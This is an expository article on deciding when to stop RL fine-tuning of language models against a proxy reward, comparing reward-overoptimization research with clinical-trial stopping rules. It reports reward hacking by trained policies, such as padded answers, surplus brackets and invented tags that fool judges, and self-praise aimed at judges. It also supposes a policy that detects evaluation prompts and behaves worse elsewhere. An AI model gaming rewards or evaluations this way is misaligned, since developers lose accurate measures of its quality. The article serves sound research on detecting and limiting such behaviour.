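# When to stop training a language model against a proxy reward

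## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and the question of when to stop

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model. By then the model already writes fluent text, because it has learned to continue large amounts of human writing and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. If the run goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, so the developer has to decide when to stop. People who run clinical trials face a related decision when they look at noisy, incomplete results while patients are still receiving treatment. Statisticians have worked for more than fifty years on when such results justify stopping a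 trial.

### What happens in a training run

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In each step of a training run, the policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. The algorithm then makes a small change to the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, so that responses that scored well become more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then responds to the next batch. At intervals, the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which the developer can return to later. An invented run that saves 20 checkpoints will serve as the example run.

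The reward often comes from a reward model, which is itself a trained network. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the annotators' choices:

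P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means little by itself.

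Some tasks need no model of human taste, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests and give a reward of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards are less noisy, but that successes may be rare and a test captures only a narrow notion of quality. Rubrics fall between these automatic checks and a model of human taste. They are written lists of criteria that a judging model applies to each response.

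Tests and rubrics can also fail through reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score without doing what the developer intended. *SimHack* (2026) presents records of 325 RL runs on coding tasks, with detected hacking logged step by step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces six types of reward hacking with rubric rewards. Shortcuts in tone and word choice tended to appear early in training, while self-praise aimed at the judge came later.

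### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward, which the developer keeps out of training, is the best available measure of true quality, though it can still be wrong. It may come from human judges, but in research it more often comes from a large reward model that stands in for them, because human labels are expensive. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label response pairs, and trains proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels.

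Suppose annotators often preferred the longer of two answers because it tended to contain more of what the user needed. A reward model fitted to these choices will give higher scores to longer answers. Early in the run this does little harm, because the policy's answers become more complete as they grow longer, and the proxy and gold rewards both rise. Later the policy has little left to add, but length still raises the score, so it pads its answers. The proxy reward keeps rising while readers like the answers less. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with a lower gold reward. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives wordy, confident-sounding answers as a typical case, and also describes a stranger one in which policies repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) that happen to raise the score.

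The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a work on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. It is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's errors may be small on average across the population of responses it learned from. Optimization then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that population, particularly those that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

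Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting when deciding when to stop. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task than on its training examples, whereas an overoptimized policy also does well on new prompts if the proxy reward grades them. Testing on new data alone will therefore not reveal overoptimization. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, follows a common and careful practice that has this limit. It removes anything that overlaps with the training data from a separate selection set, then keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that set. Because this accuracy is the training reward computed on new examples, the procedure guards against overfitting but would miss a flaw in the reward itself.

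Developers also track how far training has moved the policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Each response that the trained policy generates has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, in units called nats. If the starting policy wrote a long answer 20% of the time and the trained policy does so 80% of the time, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83 nats. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, here about 0.91. This scale is convenient because, in measurements that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2023, gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to d, then fell.

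Many runs subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. The reward model was trained on responses like those of the starting policy, so its scores are more reliable when the current policy stays close to it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason the penalty prevents extreme overoptimization. The developer still has to decide when to stop, and must also choose the strength of the penalty. Lambert notes that a stronger penalty can simply mean that the policy takes more steps to reach the same distance from the starting policy.

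### The vocabulary of trials

MADIT II, a trial of implanted defibrillators, illustrates most of the terms. It compared heart patients who received the device with those who did not. The endpoint, the outcome that a trial exists to compare, was death from any cause. The investigators carried out interim analyses, which examine the data before the last planned observation. After 1,232 patients had joined, an interim analysis showed a 31% reduction in deaths among those with the device, and the investigators ended the trial.

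Such a difference could arise by chance. A false positive is a conclusion that the treatment has an effect when it has none, and a trial's designers usually cap the probability of one at 5% or less. Each additional look at the data is another chance for a false positive. The designers therefore fix a stopping boundary before the trial begins, which sets how strong the evidence must be at each interim analysis for the trial to stop. Power, the probability that the trial detects a real effect of a given size, increases with more patients and decreases with a stricter boundary. In many trials, the investigators do not see the interim results. An independent data monitoring committee reviews them and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

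These methods are common in medicine. A trial with planned interim analyses and matching stopping boundaries has a group sequential design. According to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026), this is the most widely used adaptive design in confirmatory trials, the large studies that test whether a treatment works. About 68% of published group sequential trials stopped early.

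### The question

Let g(t) be the true quality of the policy at checkpoint t. In a run that overoptimizes, g(t) rises until some checkpoint t* and then falls. The developer never observes g(t) directly. At each scheduled check of the gold reward, or "look", the developer pays for judgments on a sample of held-out prompts and gets an estimate of g(t) with unknown error. The developer must then decide whether to continue the run based only on the looks so far.

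A stopping rule can fail in two ways. A false alarm ends the run when true quality has not declined, and loses any improvement still to come. A late stop, well after t*, wastes computation and leaves the developer with a series of deteriorating checkpoints and only noisy data for finding the best one. A good rule keeps the probability of a false alarm over the whole run below a chosen level and, within that limit, minimizes the delay after t*. In some runs quality is still rising at the planned end, and the rule should not stop those runs early.

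A full answer to the question of when to stop training includes a measurement of true quality, a rule for turning measurements into a decision, an action to take after stopping, and a person or body with the authority to order a stop.

### How far the two literatures have met

The two literatures barely overlap. No published method appears to apply a trial-style stopping boundary with a stated error rate to the gold reward of an RL fine-tuning run. Using trial methods for this purpose is mostly a reasoned transfer from neighbouring problems, not established practice. Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians lists open problems in privacy, fairness, safety guarantees and auditing, but does not include the question of when to stop a run.

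*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete answer. It is designed for cloud platforms where many customers share the same processors. The method scores the model on a downstream evaluation, by default after every 15% of the run. After two consecutive falls in that score, the platform's scheduling software automatically stops the run, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulation where 60% of the RL runs peaked and then declined while the other 40% improved to the end, the method caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise in each score to a standard deviation of 0.12, in a simulation where quality fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak, it caught 69.6% and wrongly stopped 14.0%.

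These figures depend heavily on the simulated curves. Every healthy run in the simulator keeps rising, which makes two falls in a row unlikely. If true quality has instead levelled off and the errors are independent from one look to the next, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 52% over six looks and about 97% over the 20 looks of the example run. Zhang and colleagues offer no formal error guarantee, and they say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

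Methods that control their error rates are common in work on evaluating finished models. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use clinical-trial design software to decide how many test questions a model needs to answer. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) treats sequential stopping as a separate category. These methods decide when to stop testing a model, and they may not carry over to deciding when to stop training it, because training is meant to change the model between checks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which takes a Bayesian approach to stopping evaluations, warns that its stopping decisions may become invalid if the model drifts during the evaluation.

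Research on self-modifying agents has come closer in another way. Such an agent proposes changes to its own prompts, memory or tools, and a statistical gate decides which to adopt. The simplest gate accepts any change that scores higher on a validation set. In the experiments in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), an average of 45.59% of the changes this gate accepted made the agent worse. The paper's own gate requires a set strength of evidence before accepting each change and draws on one error budget for the whole sequence, which reduced the average to 2.78%. The language model's weights stayed fixed. Other gates differ in what they guarantee. *PACE* (2026) limits the error of each individual decision, whereas *SGM* (2025) limits the probability of making any bad adoption in the whole sequence. As *Evidence-Governed Adoption of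 Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains, a guarantee over the whole sequence leaves later candidates a smaller share of the error budget, so they need larger samples, and good ones may fail to pass.

The mathematics of these gates also applies to training runs, but the default is reversed. A gate keeps the old version until the evidence favours the new one, whereas a stopping rule lets the run continue until the evidence shows a decline. A false positive therefore means adopting a worse version under a gate, but ending a healthy run under a stopping rule. A developer could instead apply the gate's rule to training and continue from a checkpoint only if the evidence shows it has improved. This would catch declines sooner, but it would interrupt training much more often when evaluations are noisy.

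Two further works apply tests of this kind to trained policies themselves. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026), which studies how a learner gathers information, divides an error budget among the checkpoints of a training run and certifies those that pass. Each certificate covers a single checkpoint. A pass implies nothing about the next checkpoint without a further assumption, such as steady improvement, which fails under overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) studies language models and sets aside part of the data for a safety test after training. If the test cannot establish with high confidence that the model meets the safety limit, the procedure returns no model. Because the test runs only once, it needs no correction for repeated looks. A developer who ran it at every checkpoint would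 need a boundary that accounts for them.

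## How true quality rises and then falls as the proxy is optimized

The harm from stopping late depends on the shape of g(t) around its peak. If quality collapses just after t*, the developer needs to check it often and use a sensitive stopping rule, whereas a slow decline leaves time to gather evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the gold reward while optimizing a proxy with two different methods. Most later work on this shape starts from their measurements.

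### A gold model in place of human judges

Plotting how true quality changes during optimization takes many measurements, and each needs many human labels to detect small differences in average preference. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead of human labellers. They generated 100,000 comparisons by scoring two responses to the same prompt with this model and labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human-written demonstrations.

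Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, so the researchers shifted them to give the starting policy an average of zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 means responses are on average half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n means more optimization. The KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They applied no KL penalty in most runs.

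One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score (0.23), and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top response was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

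### The two laws

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α determines the early gain and β determines how fast that gain erodes. Their values differ by method and by proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new results well. The evidence for the RL law is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked that it extended to the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the law. It also cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

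Larger proxies postponed the decline. In the RL runs, one value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparison data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved gold reward substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve it. Aouad and colleagues have since found a more regular relation between the amount of data and how far a policy can usefully move.

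Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. Gold reward started higher and rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They compared only these two sizes, so the result may not generalize. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines a training objective that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting policy. With the openly available Pythia models, a KL divergence that coincided with severe overoptimization at 2.8 billion parameters caused no immediate collapse at 1 billion or 6.9 billion. Developers therefore cannot safely reuse one model's KL limit for another.

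The same KL divergence means different things under different optimization methods. RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. In replies to Gao's forum post about *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the researchers say they chose KL mostly because earlier studies had used it.

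### Where the peak lies and what it costs to pass it

The RL law determines how much a late stop costs. What follows is a calculation from the law, not one of Gao and colleagues' measurements. The slope of R at distance d is α − β − β ln d. It is zero at the peak, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting d* back into the law gives a peak height of βd*. Now let x = d/d*, so that x = 1 at the peak and x = 2 at twice that distance. The gold gain as a fraction of its peak value is

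R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − ln x)

The two parameters drop out, so every run that follows the law has the same relative curve. A policy 30% past the peak distance keeps 96% of the peak gain, one 50% past it keeps 89%, and one at twice the peak distance keeps 61%. The gain falls to zero at x = e, about 2.7 times the peak distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

The example run follows this law with β = 0.1 and α = 0.330, chosen to give round numbers. Its 20 checkpoints are at d = 1, 2, ..., 20. The gold reward peaks at checkpoint 10, one standard deviation of gold reward above the starting policy.

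| Checkpoint (= d) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain (standard deviations) | Loss since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 0.52 | – |
| 5 | 25 | 0.85 | – |
| 8 | 64 | 0.98 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 11 | 121 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 169 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 324 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A third of the total gain arrives by the first checkpoint and 85% by the fifth. Between checkpoints 8 and 12, the gold reward changes by about 0.02 standard deviations, less than most evaluations could detect. This flatness makes the exact peak hard to find, but also makes finding it less important. Stopping the run at checkpoint 13 loses little of the gain, while never stopping it loses 39%.

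Predicting the peak from the early part of a run is hard because d* depends exponentially on α/β. If β in the example run were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the peak would move from checkpoint 10 to beyond checkpoint 14. If β were 0.11, the peak would come soon after checkpoint 7. A 10% error in the fitted β can therefore make the predicted stopping point 26% too early or 44% too late.

### From distance to training time

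A stopping rule is expressed in training steps, but the law is expressed in d. When Gao and colleagues ran RL without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. If successive updates push the policy in much the same direction, its total displacement is proportional to the number of updates, and for small changes the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that displacement. In the example run, checkpoints evenly spaced in training steps are therefore also evenly spaced in d.

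The relation can fail. A KL penalty makes the divergence level off, and in the maximum-entropy runs with the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, it grew in proportion to the number of steps rather than their square. When the divergence grows linearly, d grows only as the square root of time. A run that lasts twice as long as it takes to reach the peak then ends at 1.41 times the peak distance and keeps 92% of the peak gain under the RL law, compared with 61% if d had grown in proportion to time. Developers can calculate the KL divergence from the policies' own probabilities with little compute, so they can log it at each checkpoint instead of assuming either pattern.

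### Why the curve turns down

Selection can explain the early rise. The best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly ln n. The gain therefore grows with d, the square root of the divergence. Aouad and colleagues prove more generally that, when responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K).

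Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. When responses are selected for high proxy reward, noise accounts for half of the increase on average, so the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy reward but never declines.

True quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse on the responses that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving outside the range of responses on which the proxy was trained, and they interpret β as a measure of how badly the proxy fails there. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the damage more specifically to errors among the highest-scoring responses. The policy that best trades off proxy reward against a KL penalty of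 weight λ multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its proxy score. At λ = 0.1, this factor is about 148 times larger for a response scoring 1.0 than for one scoring 0.5. A weaker penalty therefore makes the outcome depend more on a few top-scoring responses. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses gave acceptable results at small KL divergences, but the results collapsed as divergence grew. A proxy that ranked only the best 10% correctly came close to the optimum at moderate divergences, even though it misjudged the rest.

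### Whether a KL penalty can replace stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran RL with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same for every penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so the gold reward levelled off there, much as if an unpenalized run had been stopped at that point. This suggests that a penalty and a stopping time both select a point on the same curve of gold reward against distance. The penalty has the disadvantage that the developer must usually choose it before seeing any of the curve.

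The proxy scores fit this account less well. At the same distance, penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized ones, so the two kinds of run must have produced different policies, even though the gold model rated them equally. A possible reason is that a penalized run takes more steps to cover the same distance, and more flaws in the proxy are found during the extra steps. A widening gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore a poor measure of harm for a stopping rule, since the gap can differ between two policies of equal gold quality. The researchers also warn that the whole result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before a run.

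Newer experiments suggest that a penalty can improve results beyond what early stopping achieves alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and applied early stopping to every run, based on the win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Smaller models showed the same pattern. One weakness of the comparison is that the same commercial model supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

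The penalty's benefit depended on the reward. On grade-school mathematics with a rule-based check, the penalty lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference at 1.5 billion. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the rule with a small language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. In a smaller model trained against such a judge, accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores rose sharply, because the model had learned to add surplus brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge.

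They also tried resetting the penalty's reference point to the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarization task, this gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence from the original policy than any fixed penalty did. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a method that keeps the policy to responses the proxy can score reliably avoided overoptimization at distances where a KL penalty failed. The gold reward therefore depends on more than distance. The law describes a run under fixed settings, so a developer who changes the algorithm or the penalty should expect a different curve.

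### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use a reward model. DPO adjusts the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response in each recorded pair relative to the rejected one. A setting controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. One might expect no overoptimization, since there is no proxy reward to exploit.

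In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize online posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the distance constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the constraint loosened, the models' win rate first rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The decline began before any example was repeated, so memorizing repeated examples cannot be the cause. Larger models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

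The RL law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The RL law and the curve quadratic in d agree near the peak but diverge far beyond it. At 1.5 times the peak distance, 89% of the peak gain remains under the RL law and 75% under the quadratic. At twice the distance, 61% remains under the RL law and none under the quadratic. The existence of a peak is therefore much better established than the rate of decline after it, and the 61% at the end of the example run may be optimistic.

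Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones was strongly related to the win rate, so a developer could not have told from those measures alone when to stop.

### Newer models and rubric rewards

Rubric rewards have produced the same rise and fall in several recent tests. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health and finance questions. With simple rubrics, win rate and scores on professional benchmarks peaked early and then dropped quickly. When the researchers refined the rubrics by comparing pairs of excellent and varied answers, the decline came much later, as expected from their account of errors among top responses.

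The clearest recent curves come from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to a separate set of questions with both that judge (the proxy score) and a stronger one from another developer that cost 20 times as much (the gold score). On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, its gold score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. Gold scores for the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models also ended below their peaks in both subjects.

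Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole gold curve but could not make it turn down. This is correct, but a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce a downturn. The highest of many noisy scores is also partly luck, so later scores tend to be lower. This probably explains some of the small medical decline, but it cannot explain a 22-point drop.

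With a better judge, true quality can keep rising throughout a run of the same length instead of peaking and then falling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge and with a strong one. Under the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training setup, peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint. A stopping rule has to work in both cases because a developer does not know beforehand whether the judge is weak or strong.

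The 25% loss can be roughly compared with the RL law's predictions. Step 450 is 2.25 times as far into training as the peak. The law would predict a 57% loss if d had grown in proportion to time, and an 11% loss if the KL divergence had. The observed loss lies between the two. The general shape carries over to rubric rewards, but testing the formula would require measurements of the divergence, and the curve is plotted only against steps.

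Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, even after training with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while those who judged overall quality without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Whether a run shows a decline can therefore depend on what the developer uses as the gold reward.

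### Verifiable rewards

A program that checks answers is often a closer proxy for the goal, but it can still accept wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes correctness fall. Let p be the share of responses that the program accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the program never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls if q grows fast enough to outweigh the gain. For example, if p rises from 80% to 90% while q rises from 10% to 25%, correctness drops from 72% to 67.5%. The researchers also produced such a decline in a language model.

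Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't be used to tell whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. The record contains prompts, responses and the check's verdicts, which look the same in both cases, so any alarm based on the record alone will go off equally often in both. In their setting, then, no stopping rule can work without some independent labels of correctness.

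*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where the true reward can be computed exactly, whereas most studies have to estimate it. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant features. One proxy reward checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features where three mattered. By the end of training, its proxy score was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

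Other faults in the check had different effects. A check that looked only at the final decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps and its true score drifted slightly downward. Random errors weakened learning, and using a language model as the judge did no harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment, they found damage every time, but its size varied too much to predict.

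Two further studies found no peak in true quality. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics did not do measurably worse when the check gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time. When the reward covered only the format of the answer, accuracy still rose, but by only 16% to 30% of the gain that the exact check produced. In the legal-reasoning run of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. A rule that stops training only when true quality declines would have let that run continue to the end, although it had stopped being worthwhile much earlier.

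Different patterns are also possible in theory. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on best-of-n and similar methods, where true quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. In the example run it rises and then falls, which is common with learned reward models and weak rubric judges. A stopping rule designed for that pattern should also give tolerable results under the others.

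### A synthetic standard and a policy without strategy

Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold standard, so their laws describe how two models' scores diverge. The experiment did not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Human judges may prefer answers that only appear to be good. If the gold model shares a flaw with the proxy, the gold reward can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, and the measured peak will come too late. The laws also describe smooth averages, but some runs decline abruptly.

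The policies in these experiments were too weak to manipulate their evaluation deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and cautioned that their laws could then stop holding. The later tests described here used open models of at most 32 billion parameters and did not look for such behaviour either. A policy that could tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones might keep its gold reward high while behaving worse elsewhere, and a curve fitted to the gold reward would not show the decline.

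## What a trial's stopping rule decides, and what corresponds to it in training

If the gold reward rises and then falls during training, a stopping rule can be based on detecting that fall. The rule must also specify how strong the evidence of a fall has to be before the run ends. In clinical trials, the strength of evidence that monitors ask for depends on the reason for stopping.

### Benefit, harm and futility

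The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives three main reasons for stopping a trial early in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Monitors can recommend stopping for benefit when there is statistically strong evidence that the treatment works, for harm when the treatment credibly raises the risk of a serious adverse outcome, and for futility when the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that the treatment works. Continuing a futile trial would waste money and expose patients needlessly.

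A trial can be futile without showing clear harm. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes a trial of enalapril in 6,090 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Within six months, 11.0% of the treated patients and 10.2% of the placebo patients had died. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the data ruled out a useful benefit, and the monitors ended the trial.

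The FDA says that it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit. A false claim of benefit does lasting damage because doctors will give the treatment to many future patients. A new treatment that appears harmful only has to be abandoned, and waiting for certainty exposes more participants to it. DeMets and colleagues explain that MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, had unequal stopping boundaries because doctors had not previously recommended drugs of this type for heart failure, since the drugs might be harmful. The trial's monitors needed a difference of 3.5 standard errors to stop for benefit at an interim analysis, but only 2.6 at first and 2.3 by the end to stop for harm. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) At a single look, chance alone produces a difference of at least 3.5 standard errors in a given direction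 about once in 4,300 trials, and one of at least 2.6 about once in 215.

Weak evidence of harm can mislead. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of atenolol after heart attacks in which deaths in the treated group were at one point higher by two standard errors. The monitors let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients the drug reduced deaths by 15%. In a trial of hormone therapy, the treated women had 1.8 times the other women's risk of coronary heart disease after one year, but the same risk after four years.

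Monitors may also want firmer evidence of harm when a treatment has other advantages. Milrinone improved heart function and the ability to exercise, so some patients might have accepted a slightly higher risk of death. The trial's monitors waited until the death count crossed the boundary for harm. By then, 168 of 561 treated patients had died, compared with 127 of 527 on placebo.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

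The closest medical precedent for overoptimization is a trial of drugs that improved a measurement while killing patients. People who have extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors began prescribing drugs that suppressed these beats, and many assumed the drugs would also prevent deaths. Suppressing the beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to observe. The clinical endpoint, the outcome itself, was death from arrhythmia (a disturbed heart rhythm).

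The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Each patient first took one or more of them openly, and only those whose early beats fell by at least 80% could enter the comparison with placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in every patient the trial compared.

DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the trial's investigators planned to test only for benefit, at a 5% false-positive rate. At its first meeting, before recruitment began, the monitoring board tightened the rate to 2.5% and added a matching boundary for harm. It called the harm boundary advisory because it wanted to be free to use its own judgment.

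In September 1988, with about 5% of the expected events recorded, the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. The tables identified the groups only as X and Y, and the board chose to wait for more data without finding out which group had received the drugs. The 19 deaths were among treated patients, and the count would have crossed the boundary for harm. But some deaths had not yet reached the database, and with those included the count was 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. If each death was equally likely to fall in either group, the first count was 3.4 standard errors from an even split and the second was 2.1. Incomplete data can similarly mislead a developer who acts on the first labels to come back, particularly if annotators finish the easy prompts first.

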